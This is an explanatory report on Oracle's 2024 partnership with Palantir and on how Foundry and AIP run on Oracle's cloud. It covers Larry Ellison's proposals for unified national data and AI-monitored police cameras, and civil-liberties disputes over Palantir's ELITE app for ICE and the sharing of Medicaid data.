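# Oracle's partnership with Palantir and Larry Ellison's plans for government AI

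## What Oracle and Palantir agreed, and how their products fit together

Oracle, co-founded by Larry Ellison, is an American technology company that sells databases, business software and cloud computing, which lets customers rent storage and processing power instead of buying their own machines. Palantir Technologies, an American company founded in 2003, makes software that links records from separate systems so that an organisation can search and analyse them together. Hospitals, banks, manufacturers, armed forces, intelligence agencies and US immigration enforcement use it. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, reported that the US military was awarding the company work without competition while agencies were ordered in a memo to find uses for its software.

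In April 2024, Oracle and Palantir agreed to run Palantir's software on Oracle's cloud and to sell the two together. Over the following year, Ellison urged governments to put all their national data where AI can read it, and critics have since interpreted the partnership in light of his proposal. The agreement itself is narrower and mostly covers where software runs and who sells it.

### The agreement of April 2024

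Oracle (2024) set out the terms in a press release on 4 April. They cover Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), Oracle's rented computing, storage and database service, and the three products that Palantir calls its flagship platforms. Foundry combines data from separate systems and lets staff use it to build analyses and applications. Gotham is for defence, intelligence and police users. The Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP) connects large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to an organisation's private data and day-to-day operations.

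Palantir agreed to move Foundry workloads (the running software and its processing) to OCI, and to make Gotham and AIP "deployable" across Oracle's various kinds of data centre. The second promise is weaker, because customers may never choose to deploy them there. Both companies would sell the products to governments and private firms, and support them. Josh Harris, a Palantir executive vice-president, described the two companies as "dedicated to defending western interests and institutions around the world".

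Oracle gave no contract value or duration, named no customer, and did not specify how much of Foundry would move. It also did not announce any pooling of data between customers. The arrangement does not tie Palantir to one host, since Google Cloud lists Foundry and AIP among the technologies behind a government service on its own infrastructure.

Many organisations already keep records in Oracle databases, and on its joint sales page with Palantir, Oracle recommends running Palantir's software on the same platform as that data. Oracle also advertises savings of 50% on computing, 70% on storage and 80% on networking compared with other large cloud companies, but does not show how it calculated these figures. Through the partnership, Palantir gains access to sites that ordinary commercial clouds do not reach.

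### Where the software can run

Oracle offers the same cloud services in seven kinds of setting and calls this "distributed cloud". The most ordinary setting is the public cloud region, a group of data centres that many customers share and Oracle's global staff operate. A defence ministry might use one for payroll or unclassified supply records, and could choose a region in its own country.

For more sensitive material, the ministry will care who else uses the machines and who administers them. Oracle's *Sovereign Cloud* describes Government Cloud as separate regions for public bodies in the United States, Britain and Australia. Only authorised users can access them, and staff must meet residency or clearance rules. A sovereign cloud keeps computing within one country or bloc and under its rules. Oracle's EU Sovereign Cloud is meant to address the concern that a foreign authority might demand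 data from the provider. Oracle employs EU residents to run it through separate EU legal entities, and those employees control the encryption keys. The separation is limited, because several customers still share the cloud and its operators take technical direction from Oracle's global engineers, although the European team decides whether to carry it out.

A ministry that wants the machines in its own building can order a Dedicated Region, a complete Oracle cloud that, according to Oracle's *Dedicated Cloud Solutions*, starts at three racks. Alloy lets a local partner brand and operate the same platform as its own, which suits a government that would rather deal with a domestic supplier than with Oracle directly.

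Classified work usually needs an air-gapped region, a data centre with no internet connection, so that a remote attacker has no direct route in. Oracle builds its Isolated Regions at sites the customer has approved and hires local staff who meet the customer's citizenship and clearance requirements. For American agencies, Oracle runs National Security Regions at the Secret and Top Secret levels.

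Oracle's Roving Edge is a line of portable devices for ships, vehicles and field units. Oracle offers a ruggedised server and a smaller unit that one person can carry like a backpack. Both work with a poor connection or none. A reconnaissance team could process its images on the spot, then synchronise the stored files with its main Oracle account once it is back online.

### How records reach Foundry

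Oracle's *Run Palantir Foundry and Artificial Intelligence Platform on OCI*, an architecture guide for prospective customers, gives the fullest technical account of how the products work together. Its central term is "tenancy", which means an isolated account on Oracle's cloud.

In Oracle's description of the data flow, data from databases, file systems and applications on the customer's own network reaches Foundry through a Palantir "on-premises agent". Data already in the customer's Oracle tenancy, for example in an Oracle database or finance application, flows to Foundry without passing through the agent. Foundry can also draw on public internet sources over encrypted connections.

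The agent is a program that the customer installs on a machine inside its own network. According to Palantir's *Agent architecture*, the customer controls the machine and Foundry controls the program. The agent makes only outbound connections, so the customer does not have to open its firewall to incoming traffic. But once a connection exists, services inside Foundry can use it to reach the customer's systems and receive their replies.

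The agent originally collected the data itself and uploaded it. Palantir's *Foundry worker vs. agent worker* calls that method "legacy". In the newer method, the agent only relays traffic, and the processing happens in Foundry. Foundry also manages the encryption key that protects the passwords to the source systems, whereas the older method kept that key on the customer's machine. Palantir regards the two methods as equally secure, but the difference would matter to a ministry that wants sole custody of its database credentials.

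Palantir's *Core concepts* distinguishes a "sync", which copies records into Foundry in batches or as a continuous stream, from a "virtual table", which lets Foundry work with a table that remains in an outside system. Integrating data therefore doesn't require putting it all in one store. But copying is a standard way to use Foundry, and some types of source don't support virtual tables.

Inside Foundry, the records pass into what Palantir calls the ontology. This layer turns rows in tables into representations of real things, such as a factory, an order or a payment, along with the links between them and the actions that users may take. Analysts, applications and AI models can then work with those objects without having to identify which database each fact came from. Foundry can also send a decision made there back through the agent to change a record in the original system.

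A health ministry, for example, might keep hospital admissions in a database in its own data centre, vaccinations in files on a regional server, and prescriptions in an Oracle database in its OCI tenancy. Foundry would reach the first two through the agent and the third from within Oracle's cloud. The ministry's staff and Palantir's engineers would set up a sync for each source and match the records, perhaps by patient number. The ontology would then contain a "patient" with admissions, vaccinations and prescriptions attached.

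An official can then use AIP to ask in ordinary language which recently discharged patients over 70 have missed a vaccination and take a drug that weakens immunity. Before, somebody would have had to obtain three extracts and join them by hand. If the official approves a reminder, Foundry can write it back to the hospital system. The three original systems still exist, but each patient's linked history is now available to the ministry in a fourth place.

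Permissions become harder to manage at that point. Palantir's *Security Overview* says that mandatory controls, such as a "marking" on personal data, carry over to any data derived from it. Discretionary filters on rows and columns limit what a person can read in Foundry but do not carry over to exported data. If the ministry hid diagnoses only with a column filter, someone with full access could export the table without that restriction.

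Oracle also sells hospital-records software called Oracle Health, formerly Cerner. A ready-made connector from Oracle Health to Foundry would speed up this kind of project. Oracle's architecture guide lists such a connector among features that are "forward-looking and not currently implemented" and would need custom work.

### Who runs Foundry, and who can read the data

Foundry can run in the customer's own Oracle tenancy or in one that belongs to Palantir. Oracle specifies a single-tenant installation in either case, so two ministries would not share one copy. Palantir administers Foundry in both cases. Customers cannot deploy it on OCI themselves, and Palantir's engineers configure the servers and networks it runs on. The installation also connects to two Palantir systems outside Oracle's cloud: a "management plane" that coordinates many customers' environments, and Apollo, which delivers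 updates and monitors the software.

The account's owner therefore does not necessarily run everything in it. Under Palantir's *shared security responsibility model*, the customer controls its data, its users and their permissions, while Palantir handles the operating systems, firewalls, encryption and updates.

The published documents do not establish whether a Palantir or Oracle employee could read a patient's record. Palantir encrypts data in storage and in transit, but software usually has to decrypt records to analyse them. Palantir's security overview describes access by the customer's users in detail but does not cover access by its own staff. Every Palantir service produces audit logs, which go to restricted storage within 24 hours and which customers can export for inspection. Oracle does not specify whether these logs capture everything an administrator does. In the terms of one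 British public contract, Palantir excluded personal data and customer content from the usage data it may collect to improve its products, but this exclusion does not determine who may see such data during maintenance.

Whether Oracle could access customers' data depends more on the deployment. Oracle lets customers keep encryption keys in outside systems that it cannot reach, which would protect stored data from its staff. The Foundry guide includes Oracle's own key service but does not state who controls the keys. Palantir's *Protecting your self-hosted Foundry installation* warns that unauthorised access to the hardware could let an attacker bypass security controls. Oracle has custody of that hardware in a public region, while a Dedicated or Isolated Region is on a site the customer has chosen.

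An air-gapped site would also need a different design from the published one, in which Foundry connects to Palantir's outside systems over the internet. The guide has no version for a disconnected site. Because of these gaps, a ministry would have to use its contract, the staff clearances it demands and its choice of who holds the keys to settle whether either company can read its records. The gaps are not evidence that either company reads its customers' records.

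### From announcement to customers

On 9 July 2024 Oracle (2024) announced that Foundry and AIP had passed certification on OCI and were generally available in all seven settings. The announcement did not mention Gotham, which Palantir built for police and intelligence work, although the April agreement had included it. Oracle's *Solutions for Global Defense Alliances*, a sales page from 2026, lists only Foundry and AIP as certified, and on its Isolated Regions page Oracle still promises that Palantir "will make" Gotham deployable. Some customer may run Gotham on OCI under a private or classified arrangement, but it is not among the products on open sale.

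Oracle extended the partnership in June 2025 by launching the Oracle Defense Ecosystem with ten initial members (Oracle, 2025). It helps young defence-technology companies sell to the United States and its allies by giving them sales support, advice on military procurement and the use of secure offices. An offer named "Palantir for Builders" lets members use Foundry and AIP on OCI for their own operations and product development, and Oracle advertises discounted licences. The members are suppliers, so their use of Foundry does not show that any ministry has adopted it.

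In June 2026 Oracle added a third cohort of ten companies to its ecosystem, including makers of underwater robots, counter-drone systems and software for passing sensor data to weapons (Oracle, 2026). Oracle also said the Royal Navy had used Roving Edge devices for classified work during Operation HIGHMAST. The software came from Whitespace, a member of the ecosystem, rather than from Palantir.

Neither company appears to have publicly named a government that runs Palantir's software on Oracle's cloud, or disclosed the value of such a contract. Oracle's *Mission-First Sovereign Cloud* presents NATO, the Royal Navy, Singapore's defence ministry and the US military as users of Oracle's technology. The same page repeats a recommendation from Harris in the 2024 press release and lists Palantir developer programmes among the benefits of Defense Ecosystem membership, but it does not connect Palantir's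 software with any of those four users. Defence customers often keep their suppliers secret, so there may be undisclosed customers, but the scale of the joint business is unknown.

Oracle's own government business is easier to measure. On 23 July 2026 the US Department of War, the renamed Defense Department, announced an agreement of up to ten years for Oracle software. In the department's *DOW Awards a Nearly $7 Billion Oracle Agreement* (2026), officials projected that replacing scattered purchases with one contract, chiefly for software on the military's own premises, would save at least $441 million. Oracle (2026) put the value at $3.31 billion for the first five years and $6.99 billion if the department takes up the option for five more. The official notice, reproduced in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above*, records that the Navy made the award without competition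 and committed no money at signing. As Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Oracle wins Pentagon software deal worth up to $7bn*, the $6.99 billion is therefore a ceiling on spending.

A smaller award is more relevant because it pays for OCI itself. In February 2026 Oracle (2026) announced an $88 million Air Force order, running until December 2028, for Cloud One, a programme that supplies cloud services to military users. Neither award is a Palantir contract. A unit that buys Oracle capacity through Cloud One might in principle run Foundry on it, but Oracle mentions no such plan.

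## Ellison's case for unified national data and AI supervision

Ellison, Oracle's chairman and chief technology officer, has argued since 2001 that governments keep their records in too many places. He made the broadest version of this argument to officials in Dubai in February 2025. Five months earlier, he had told financial analysts how AI could use the same cameras to supervise both police officers and the public. The two talks concern different products and rest on different reasoning.

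### The argument in Dubai

On 12 February 2025, Ellison spoke by video link to the World Governments Summit, a gathering of heads of state, ministers and executives, in an interview with former British prime minister Tony Blair. In remarks quoted by The Sociable, he began by saying that developers train AI models mainly on public internet data, which does not include a country's health records.

A model can answer questions about records it was never trained on if someone supplies them with the question. In the World Governments Summit's *Oracle CTO* (2025), the organisers' press release, Ellison calls these records "context". Governments already hold plenty of them, but they are scattered. In *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports Ellison saying that there is no single place to find all the data about a country and that one has to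 "go to these 3,000 databases", a number that seems illustrative.

Ellison wanted governments to move all their data onto one platform that an AI model can read, "and then ask whatever question you like". He called this step the "missing link". Bloomberg Law's *Oracle’s Ellison Calls for Governments to Unify Data to Feed AI* (2025) listed health, agriculture, infrastructure, procurement and borders among the subjects the database would cover. It gave Britain and the United Arab Emirates as examples of countries with rich population data.

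The case for combining all government data, rather than only the datasets one project needs, is strongest for questions that involve several departments. A health ministry trying to explain an outbreak in one district might need water, farming and border records as well as hospital admissions. Officials can't always predict which records they will need, and negotiating access to each source after the outbreak begins could take longer than the outbreak lasts.

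Ellison claimed benefits in areas including health and farming. For health, he said, a model would need a population's diagnostic results, electronic health records and genomic data, and would help doctors diagnose disease earlier, improve treatments and lower costs. For farming, it would need data on a country's farms, utilities, borders and climate. The year before, he had described to investors a national map of what each farm grows and how much, which a government could use to raise output and plan transport. He also told Blair that he was working on rice and maize that need no fertiliser, but it is not clear why breeding them would require a national database.

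On fraud, Ellison pointed to the misspent money that Elon Musk said he had found as head of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. Ellison said governments' current digital tools were "so primitive that a lot of people have been able to defeat them". The fraud argument for unified data does not depend on Musk's examples, because a pensions office cannot easily spot payments to a dead person if another agency holds the death records.

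Ellison said that privacy requirements mean each country needs its own secure data centres. He compared them to airports and ports, which are of little use to a country unless they are on its own soil. Keeping data within the country addresses the fear that a foreign state or company might access the records, but it does not limit how the home government may use them.

### The police-camera pitch of September 2024

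The phrase that critics quote most often comes from an earlier and very different occasion, Oracle's annual meeting for financial analysts on 12 September 2024. Oracle's replay page (2024) lists a question-and-answer session with Ellison that lasted about 75 minutes. 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* is hostile to his ideas but prints a long transcription of the relevant passage, so readers can follow his reasoning.

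He starts with schools, where AI cameras would immediately recognise anyone who did not belong on campus and alert someone, so that the school could "lock down". He then turns to police body cameras, which he says Oracle has "completely redesigned". Oracle's version has two lenses attached to a vest and connected to the officer's smartphone. He puts its cost at $70 and guesses that an ordinary body camera costs $7,000.

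The main change is that the officer cannot switch the camera off. An officer asks Oracle for two minutes of privacy to use the bathroom, or an hour to have lunch with friends. Oracle appears to grant the request, but Ellison acknowledges, "The truth is, we don't really turn it off." The camera keeps recording, and nobody can watch that footage without a court order. Ellison presents this as a fair bargain in which the officer gets privacy from colleagues and superiors, while a judge can still find out what happened if footage of a supposed bathroom break is later needed as evidence.

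Ellison then explains the purpose of the design with the case of Tyre Nichols, who died in January 2023 after five Memphis police officers beat him. With Oracle's system, he says, "that can't happen because it'd be on TV at headquarters". AI would monitor the video so that no person had to watch the screens. It would recognise the beating as an event that needed attention and sound an alarm, and the chief of police would know immediately.

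An alarm could bring in a supervisor in time to stop the violence, and officers who knew about the alarm might never begin it. Ellison is describing this deterrent effect when he says that the police "would be on their best behavior" under constant watch. He then extends it to everyone else, saying that "Citizens will be on their best behavior" too because the system would constantly record them and report what they do. He calls the record "unimpeachable", mentions the cameras on cars, and says that AI will report any problem with officers to the sheriff, the chief or whoever else needs to take control.

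Ellison says police should use drones to follow cars instead of chasing them at high speed. He says an autonomous drone could also spot a forest fire, descend and look for anyone nearby who might have left a campfire unattended or set the fire deliberately.

Most of the passage concerns police misconduct, and the citizens in the famous sentence are mainly those who come before a police camera. Quoting the sentence alone omits this context. Still, the remark is not only about police, because Ellison presents the public's good behaviour as a benefit of the system, and his school cameras and drones would watch people who are not police officers.

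He says that AI is "constantly monitoring video" but doesn't explain whether it would also analyse the sealed footage, or who would hold that footage. He says the video goes to "headquarters", which suggests the police department, but he also promises that "we won't listen in", which suggests that Oracle could. 404 Media assumes that Oracle would store and analyse the recordings.

In the transcription, Ellison expresses no alarm about the future of constant recording he describes. He quotes a price, compares it with the competition's and talks throughout about "our body cameras". Some later coverage makes him sound more like an observer, and readers could mistake his remarks for a warning. Hetzner (2024), in *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state*, framed them as a prediction, though he added that Ellison saw a business opportunity. A year later, Fortune (2025) again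 wrote that Ellison had "predicted" this future.

Oracle was already selling to police forces. Before the meeting, it had announced a police records system and a set of roof-mounted vehicle cameras, one of which reads number plates. In October 2025 it added body cameras and AI voice controls to the range (Oracle, 2025).

### From identity cards to health records

Ellison first proposed combining state records nationally after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a television interview that month, excerpted by the mailing list Politech (2001), he called for a national identity card containing a digitised photograph and thumbprint, backed by a database. Travellers at an airport would put the card in a reader and a thumb on a scanner to confirm their identity. He said Oracle would provide the software "absolutely free".

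Ellison wanted more than an identity check. In a *Wall Street Journal* article quoted by Jewish World Review, he proposed combining "myriad government databases", such as Social Security and law-enforcement records, in "a single national file". He did not accept that this meant more tracking. In a recording on *National ID at the Crossroads*, a page by the American privacy group EPIC, he says the government should not create more databases to track people, because "we have too many databases" already. On this view, a single file would replace many existing ones.

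The Los Angeles Times article *National ID Card System Failing to Attract Supporters* reports that Ellison took the proposal to Attorney General John Ashcroft, Senator Dianne Feinstein and the CIA, Oracle's first customer. A White House spokesman said the administration was not considering a mandatory card, the Justice Department said it was not planning even a voluntary one, and Feinstein wanted a system only for non-citizens entering the country.

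Two decades later he returned to the idea with a different purpose. In June 2022 Oracle completed its $28.3 billion purchase of Cerner, now Oracle Health. Within days Ellison announced that Oracle would build "a unified national health records database" on top of thousands of separate hospital databases (Bloomberg News, *Oracle's Ellison Pitches US Health Database With Power of Cerner*, 2022).

*Larry Ellison Outlines How Oracle Can Help Shape a New Future*, Oracle's own account by Lindquist, gives more concrete reasons than Ellison gave in Dubai. A Californian who needs emergency care in Cleveland may meet doctors who cannot easily look up the patient's blood type or allergies. Public officials have a similar problem on a larger scale. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the authorities sent a hospital ship to New York, fearing a shortage of beds. Ellison said the ship was never used and that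 officials had worried without having any data.

As a safeguard, the 2022 plan would keep records in the national database anonymous until each patient consented to be identified, so that public health officials could "count the people, but not name the people". That autumn, Ellison also proposed a global database, with countries sharing some of their data, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle wants to create ‘global’ healthcare database, co-founder says*.

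Neither the organisers' account of the Dubai talk nor Quiroz-Gutierrez's mentions anonymity or consent. In both, Ellison answers the privacy question by pointing to secure domestic data centres. The change matters because he now had more uses in mind for the data. Officials can count influenza cases without names, but they cannot stop a fraudulent payment unless they know who is receiving it. A database meant for both tasks must be able to identify people at least some of the time.

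### Sovereign clouds and private data

Ellison's remarks to investors connect this history to Oracle's cloud business. On the company's earnings call of 11 March 2024, he said that every government "is going to want a sovereign cloud" and a dedicated region of its own, according to Equibles' unofficial *Earnings Call Transcript*.

A bank analyst then asked about a product that one of Oracle's consulting partners had called "government in a box". The analyst had heard that Oracle was working with Musk's satellite internet service Starlink and "the Tony Blair Project" on software that could run a whole country's digital operations. Ellison described something similar without using the phrase. He said Serbia was standardising on Oracle's cloud for its national government, and Oracle was automating the country's healthcare. He said Oracle could also supply governments with software for procurement,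 accounting and recruitment, connect rural schools and hospitals through Starlink, and map farm output. AI, he added, could help Albania bring its laws into line with the European Union's in 18 months to two years, a task that had taken Serbia eight years.

A week later Oracle (2024) announced that it and the chip maker Nvidia would sell "sovereign AI" to governments and companies. The Palantir agreement followed on 4 April. So when Ellison spoke to Blair, Oracle had been selling the foundations of his proposal for at least a year.

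In October 2025, Ellison made a more general version of the same argument at Oracle's customer conference. According to Computer Weekly's *AI will create a better world, says Oracle's Ellison*, he called training models on public data an enormous business but said that having them reason over private data would be even more valuable. He added that Oracle already held much of that data because of its long history in databases. "Private" here means data that its owners have not published, and the customers who joined Oracle's chief executive on stage were companies such as Marriott, so the speech was not a proposal about state records. But it shares the Dubai talk's premise that the most useful information is what a model cannot find on the internet.

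At the next conference, on 27 October 2026, Ellison promoted Oracle Health's AI modules to hospitals that use records software from its competitor Epic (Bruce, 2026, *Larry Ellison’s AI pitch to Epic hospitals*). He also predicted that AI would bring in a universal income and that most cancers would be gone in five to ten years (Nagraj, 2026, *AI will bring in universal income and everyone will get wealthier*). These promises about AI's benefits are larger than those he made in Dubai, but they don't address how governments should store their data.

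### How the statements compare with the Palantir agreement

The agreement matches Ellison's argument in two respects. He wants countries to keep their data within their borders, and the partners offer Palantir's software in sovereign clouds and in data centres on a customer's own premises. He also wants governments to combine scattered records so that AI can use them. Palantir's Foundry combines records, and its AIP lets officials query them through a language model. A government that accepted the argument he made in Dubai could buy much of what it needed from the two companies.

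But the April 2024 press release does not quote Ellison, and it mentions neither surveillance of citizens nor a unified national database. Foundry links the records a customer chooses to connect, which might be those of one hospital group or one army. Ellison's proposal would instead require a government to bring its ministries together under a common authority, which no software contract can do by itself. Foundry can also use some tables without moving them, whereas Ellison told his Dubai audience that governments "have to move it all" into one platform. His 2022 plan for a layer on top of existing hospital databases was closer to Palantir's approach.

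Ellison's police pitch is even less connected to the agreement. He was describing Oracle's own cameras and AI monitoring, and he does not mention Palantir in the published passage. Gotham, Palantir's police product, was not on general sale on Oracle's cloud when he spoke.

The timing does not show how Ellison's proposal and the Palantir partnership are related. The agreement came ten months before the Dubai talk, so it was not a response to the talk, but Ellison had held the underlying idea since 2001 and was promoting sovereign clouds three weeks before the companies announced their deal. Stronger evidence would be a contract under which a government used Foundry on Oracle's cloud to join records across its ministries, or an internal document stating this aim, but neither has come to light.

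### What Oracle stands to gain

Oracle has a large and direct commercial interest in the proposal. It sells databases, the cloud regions that would house them and the hospital software that produces many of the records. Ellison's insistence on domestic data centres would increase Oracle's potential sales, since each country would need its own. CRN's *Oracle Q3 2024* reported that in March 2024 Oracle had 13 dedicated and partner-run regions in operation and 18 under construction, and had signed contracts for five more in a single quarter. "We're the only ones in this business," Ellison told investors on the earnings call, saying that Microsoft, Amazon and Google did not compete for this work.

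The same question arose in 2001. Ellison said he had offered the identity-card software for free to avoid any appearance of profiteering, according to eWeek's *True Colors*. The Register (2001) pointed out that Oracle could still expect to earn money later from consulting and further applications.

Officials who have tried to match records across agencies would recognise the problem Ellison describes, even though his company is paid to solve such problems. His commercial interest is a stronger reason to question his remedy. A government could give AI access to linked records while leaving them in their current systems, or join only the datasets that a particular service requires. Ellison recommends moving all the records to a single new platform, which would also create the most work for Oracle, which sells databases and data centres.

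## What civil-liberties critics object to, and how the companies answer

Critics of Oracle and Palantir object to different things. In 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) each published a detailed criticism of Palantir's work for US immigration enforcement. The ACLU's was Feng and Stanley's *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign* (2026). Neither publication discusses the April 2024 agreement or mentions Oracle or Ellison, and neither group claims that Palantir's immigration tools run on Oracle's cloud. The objections to Ellison's remarks and to Oracle's business in China come mainly from journalists, who also consulted human-rights researchers about the business in China.

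### Ellison's cameras

404 Media, a technology news site, responded to Ellison's police-camera pitch passage by passage. It mainly objected that police and schools already use versions of these systems, which often make mistakes. School scanners have mistaken notebooks for weapons and missed real weapons. Facial recognition has misidentified Black men, and police have responded to supposed gunshots when no shots had been fired. Such errors could do more harm under Ellison's design, because an AI alarm might lock down a school or summon officers before anyone had checked the video.

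Ellison called the record "unimpeachable", and 404 Media replied that these technologies are anything but. They were partly talking about different things, because a camera may record a scene accurately while the software mistakes a game for a fight or matches a face to the wrong name. Someone could use the stored video to correct the error, but only after the alarm had gone off.

Some of 404 Media's examples involve no technical error, such as police using drones to watch homeless encampments, house parties and a person bouncing a ball against a garage. When watching people takes little effort, police can pursue trivial matters they would once have ignored. Critics of AI cameras in South Africa say that bias in the systems has created a "new Apartheid".

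404 Media also objects to a private company holding the footage. American states' rules already differ on whether journalists and police-accountability groups can obtain body-camera video from a public department. If Oracle stored and analysed the video, it would be less clear who could see it and when. Ellison's promise to require a court order does not settle this, because it covers only what the camera records after an officer has asked for privacy. Hetzner, who compared Ellison's vision to China's social credit system, reported that Fortune had asked Oracle to clarify the remarks and received no reply.

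### What ELITE does

EFF and Palantir disagree about a tool already in use, an app called ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement). Palantir built it for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people from inside the United States. In January 2026, 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* revealed how the app works, using internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony. An officer sees a map of potential deportation targets and can open a dossier on each one. The app also gives a "confidence score" for each person's current address.

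According to Feng and Stanley, the dossier includes a name, photograph, date of birth and the number that immigration authorities assign to a non-citizen. The data comes from the immigration-benefits agency, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and a source named CLEAR, probably a commercial database that Thomson Reuters sells to police. HHS oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. ICE may therefore have the home address that a patient gave Medicaid to see a doctor.

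Palantir and its critics disagree about whether its ELITE tool finds particular people or neighbourhoods to target. ICE agents testified that it showed how many people in an area had an "immigration nexus". Feng and Stanley say that this term covers anyone who has dealt with an immigration agency, including naturalised citizens. 404 Media reported that ICE used the tool to find places where it might detain many people. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, describes a more limited tool in its public AI inventory and promises that staff will verify the AI's output.

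### The exchange between EFF and Palantir

EFF responded on the day 404 Media published its report. EFF wrote that agencies have to collect information to provide services or levy taxes, but it warned against pooling those records and against using them for unrelated purposes, a practice known as function creep.

Critics argue that people who gave a health programme their address could reasonably expect it to be used for health care, and had no chance to refuse its use in a raid. They also object to the power that combined records give the state. Separate record systems make it harder for officials to assemble a full picture of someone's life, and joining them removes that obstacle for every later government too. People may also respond by avoiding services they need, which would harm public health and make the records less complete.

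Palantir published a rebuttal, and its staff spoke with EFF on 2 February. EFF also sent the company a letter asking how it applied its human-rights policy to ICE. In its reply of 6 March, Palantir (2026) said that ELITE shows the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders or serious criminal charges, and is "not for mass prioritization" of locations. It described its role as "data integration", saying that its software joins data ICE is already entitled to use, including some that other departments share under formal agreements.

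Palantir's defence is partly convincing, because the combined records can show that a court has suspended someone's removal or that the person's legal status rules it out. An officer without that information might arrest someone whom the government has no right to deport. Palantir also said that its software keeps an "indelible" log of what users do, which investigators can use to find abuse.

EFF replied in April that Palantir had given "a legal answer to a human rights question". Palantir had publicly adopted the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which say a company should look for foreseeable harm throughout a contract and act on credible reports of it. In its letter, Palantir called its legal duties "the floor" for assessing risk. EFF therefore wanted to know what reports of misuse Palantir had received and what it had changed in response. Palantir cited confidentiality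 and described its general procedures, but gave no example from its work for ICE.

EFF also disputed the facts. In the Oregon testimony, agents said they used ELITE to decide where to conduct sweeps. 404 Media had published a reconstruction of a leaked user guide in *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. The guide included instructions on how to switch off filters and "display all targets within a Special Operations dataset". Palantir may have designed ELITE mainly to find named individuals, but the testimony is better evidence of how ICE used it.

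Palantir argues more broadly that a responsible company should work with institutions whose tasks bring rights such as security and privacy into tension, rather than abandon those institutions. Whether this justifies the ICE contract depends on whether Palantir's involvement restrains the agency. Officers of ICE's deportation branch now carry ELITE on their phones. Yet in 2020 Palantir told Amnesty International that it had declined contracts with that branch because of possible serious human-rights violations, according to a passage quoted by the British health charity Medact (2026).

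Feng and Stanley place the main responsibility on the Trump administration, but offer several tests of how much a supplier shares. They write that nobody would blame Microsoft if border agents used an Excel spreadsheet in an abusive operation. They consider a supplier more culpable if it proposes the work, tailors the tool to an abusive campaign or has expertise that few others possess. They admit that they do not know all the answers. The expertise test seems relevant to Palantir, because ICE justified giving it one contract without competition by calling it the only provider able to meet the agency's needs.

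Palantir's software can restrict what each user sees, but ICE decides who becomes a user, and later reporting showed the weakness of relying on such controls. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) quoted a deportation officer who said recruits could use ELITE before their full background checks were complete. Five ICE officials said the app was standard on officers' phones. Loftus also found that the government had never published a legally required privacy assessment of the app. DHS and Palantir did not respond to his questions.

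### The Medicaid records in court

A lawsuit by more than 20 Democratic state attorneys general tested Palantir's claim that the law governs what data ICE may add. In December 2025 Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, allowed health officials to give ICE certain Medicaid details, including addresses, about immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued. Under that ruling, data collected for one purpose can legally be used for another, at least within limits.

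The government then exceeded those limits. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* reported in July 2026 that Medicaid officials had sent ICE a dataset on millions of people in January, including people in the country legally, and that ICE had passed improperly shared data to Palantir. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. Chhabria suspended the sharing in May, but officials later sent ICE the dataset on millions of people again by mistake. ICE said it had deleted that file and had not used it for enforcement. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January version.

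Palantir told NPR that it had purged the data on the government's instruction and that its staff use customers' data only to help integrate and analyse it. Federal officials disclosed that the data had gone to Palantir through a Microsoft Teams chat and that they had since deleted it from the chat. NPR did not report that the data reached ELITE, so the case does not show that ICE used it to find anyone. Logs inside Palantir's software are still an incomplete safeguard, as the case illustrates, because they would not necessarily record a file sent by chat.

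The courts have not settled how far such sharing may go. In September Chhabria told the states and the administration to agree on the scope of his order, according to Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*. In a separate case, a New York judge refused to block an HHS plan to share aid recipients' information with DHS and other agencies. Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info* reported that the non-profit groups challenging the plan had failed to show irreparable harm, a finding that does not establish that the plan is lawful.

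### "Information silos" and the question of a master database

ELITE is part of a wider effort to join federal records. On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "eliminating information silos" that required agencies to give designated federal officials access to unclassified records and to remove barriers to sharing them. Its stated purpose was to stop waste, fraud and abuse. Ellison had made the fraud argument in Dubai five weeks earlier, but no public evidence suggests that his talk influenced the order. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that the administration had expanded Palantir's federal work and that several agencies now used Foundry, which could make their data easier to merge.

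Cindy Cohn, EFF's executive director, compared the plan to Total Information Awareness, an early-2000s government programme to search many kinds of records for signs of terrorism. Officials publicly stopped that programme after an outcry. In February 2026, EPIC and a coalition of civil-rights groups told a Senate committee that DHS had built "comprehensive dossiers on all people in the United States" (EPIC, 2026). But ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, told Congress that month that "there is no database that's tracking United States citizens" (quoted in Office of Rep. Goldman, 2026).

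Palantir denies that it is building a master database to unify records across federal departments. It says each customer's copy of its software is legally, technically and operationally separate, and that any sharing between departments must comply with the Privacy Act of 1974. It calls a master list for the surveillance of citizens "fundamentally at odds with Palantir’s values". Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has not proposed such a list, but he has urged governments to put all their data on one platform, which is close to the project Palantir has rejected.

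EFF replied that it had never accused Palantir of building a single database. Its concern was that an ICE agent can search many databases through one screen, so for the agent their separation may be "a distinction without a difference". EFF is right about the agent's power over the person in the search results, but the design still matters for security and deletion, because someone can steal each extra copy or, as in the Medicaid case, lose track of it. The function-creep objection applies more to Ellison's proposal than to Palantir's product, because under his proposal a government would move every kind of record before knowing which questions it wanted to ask.

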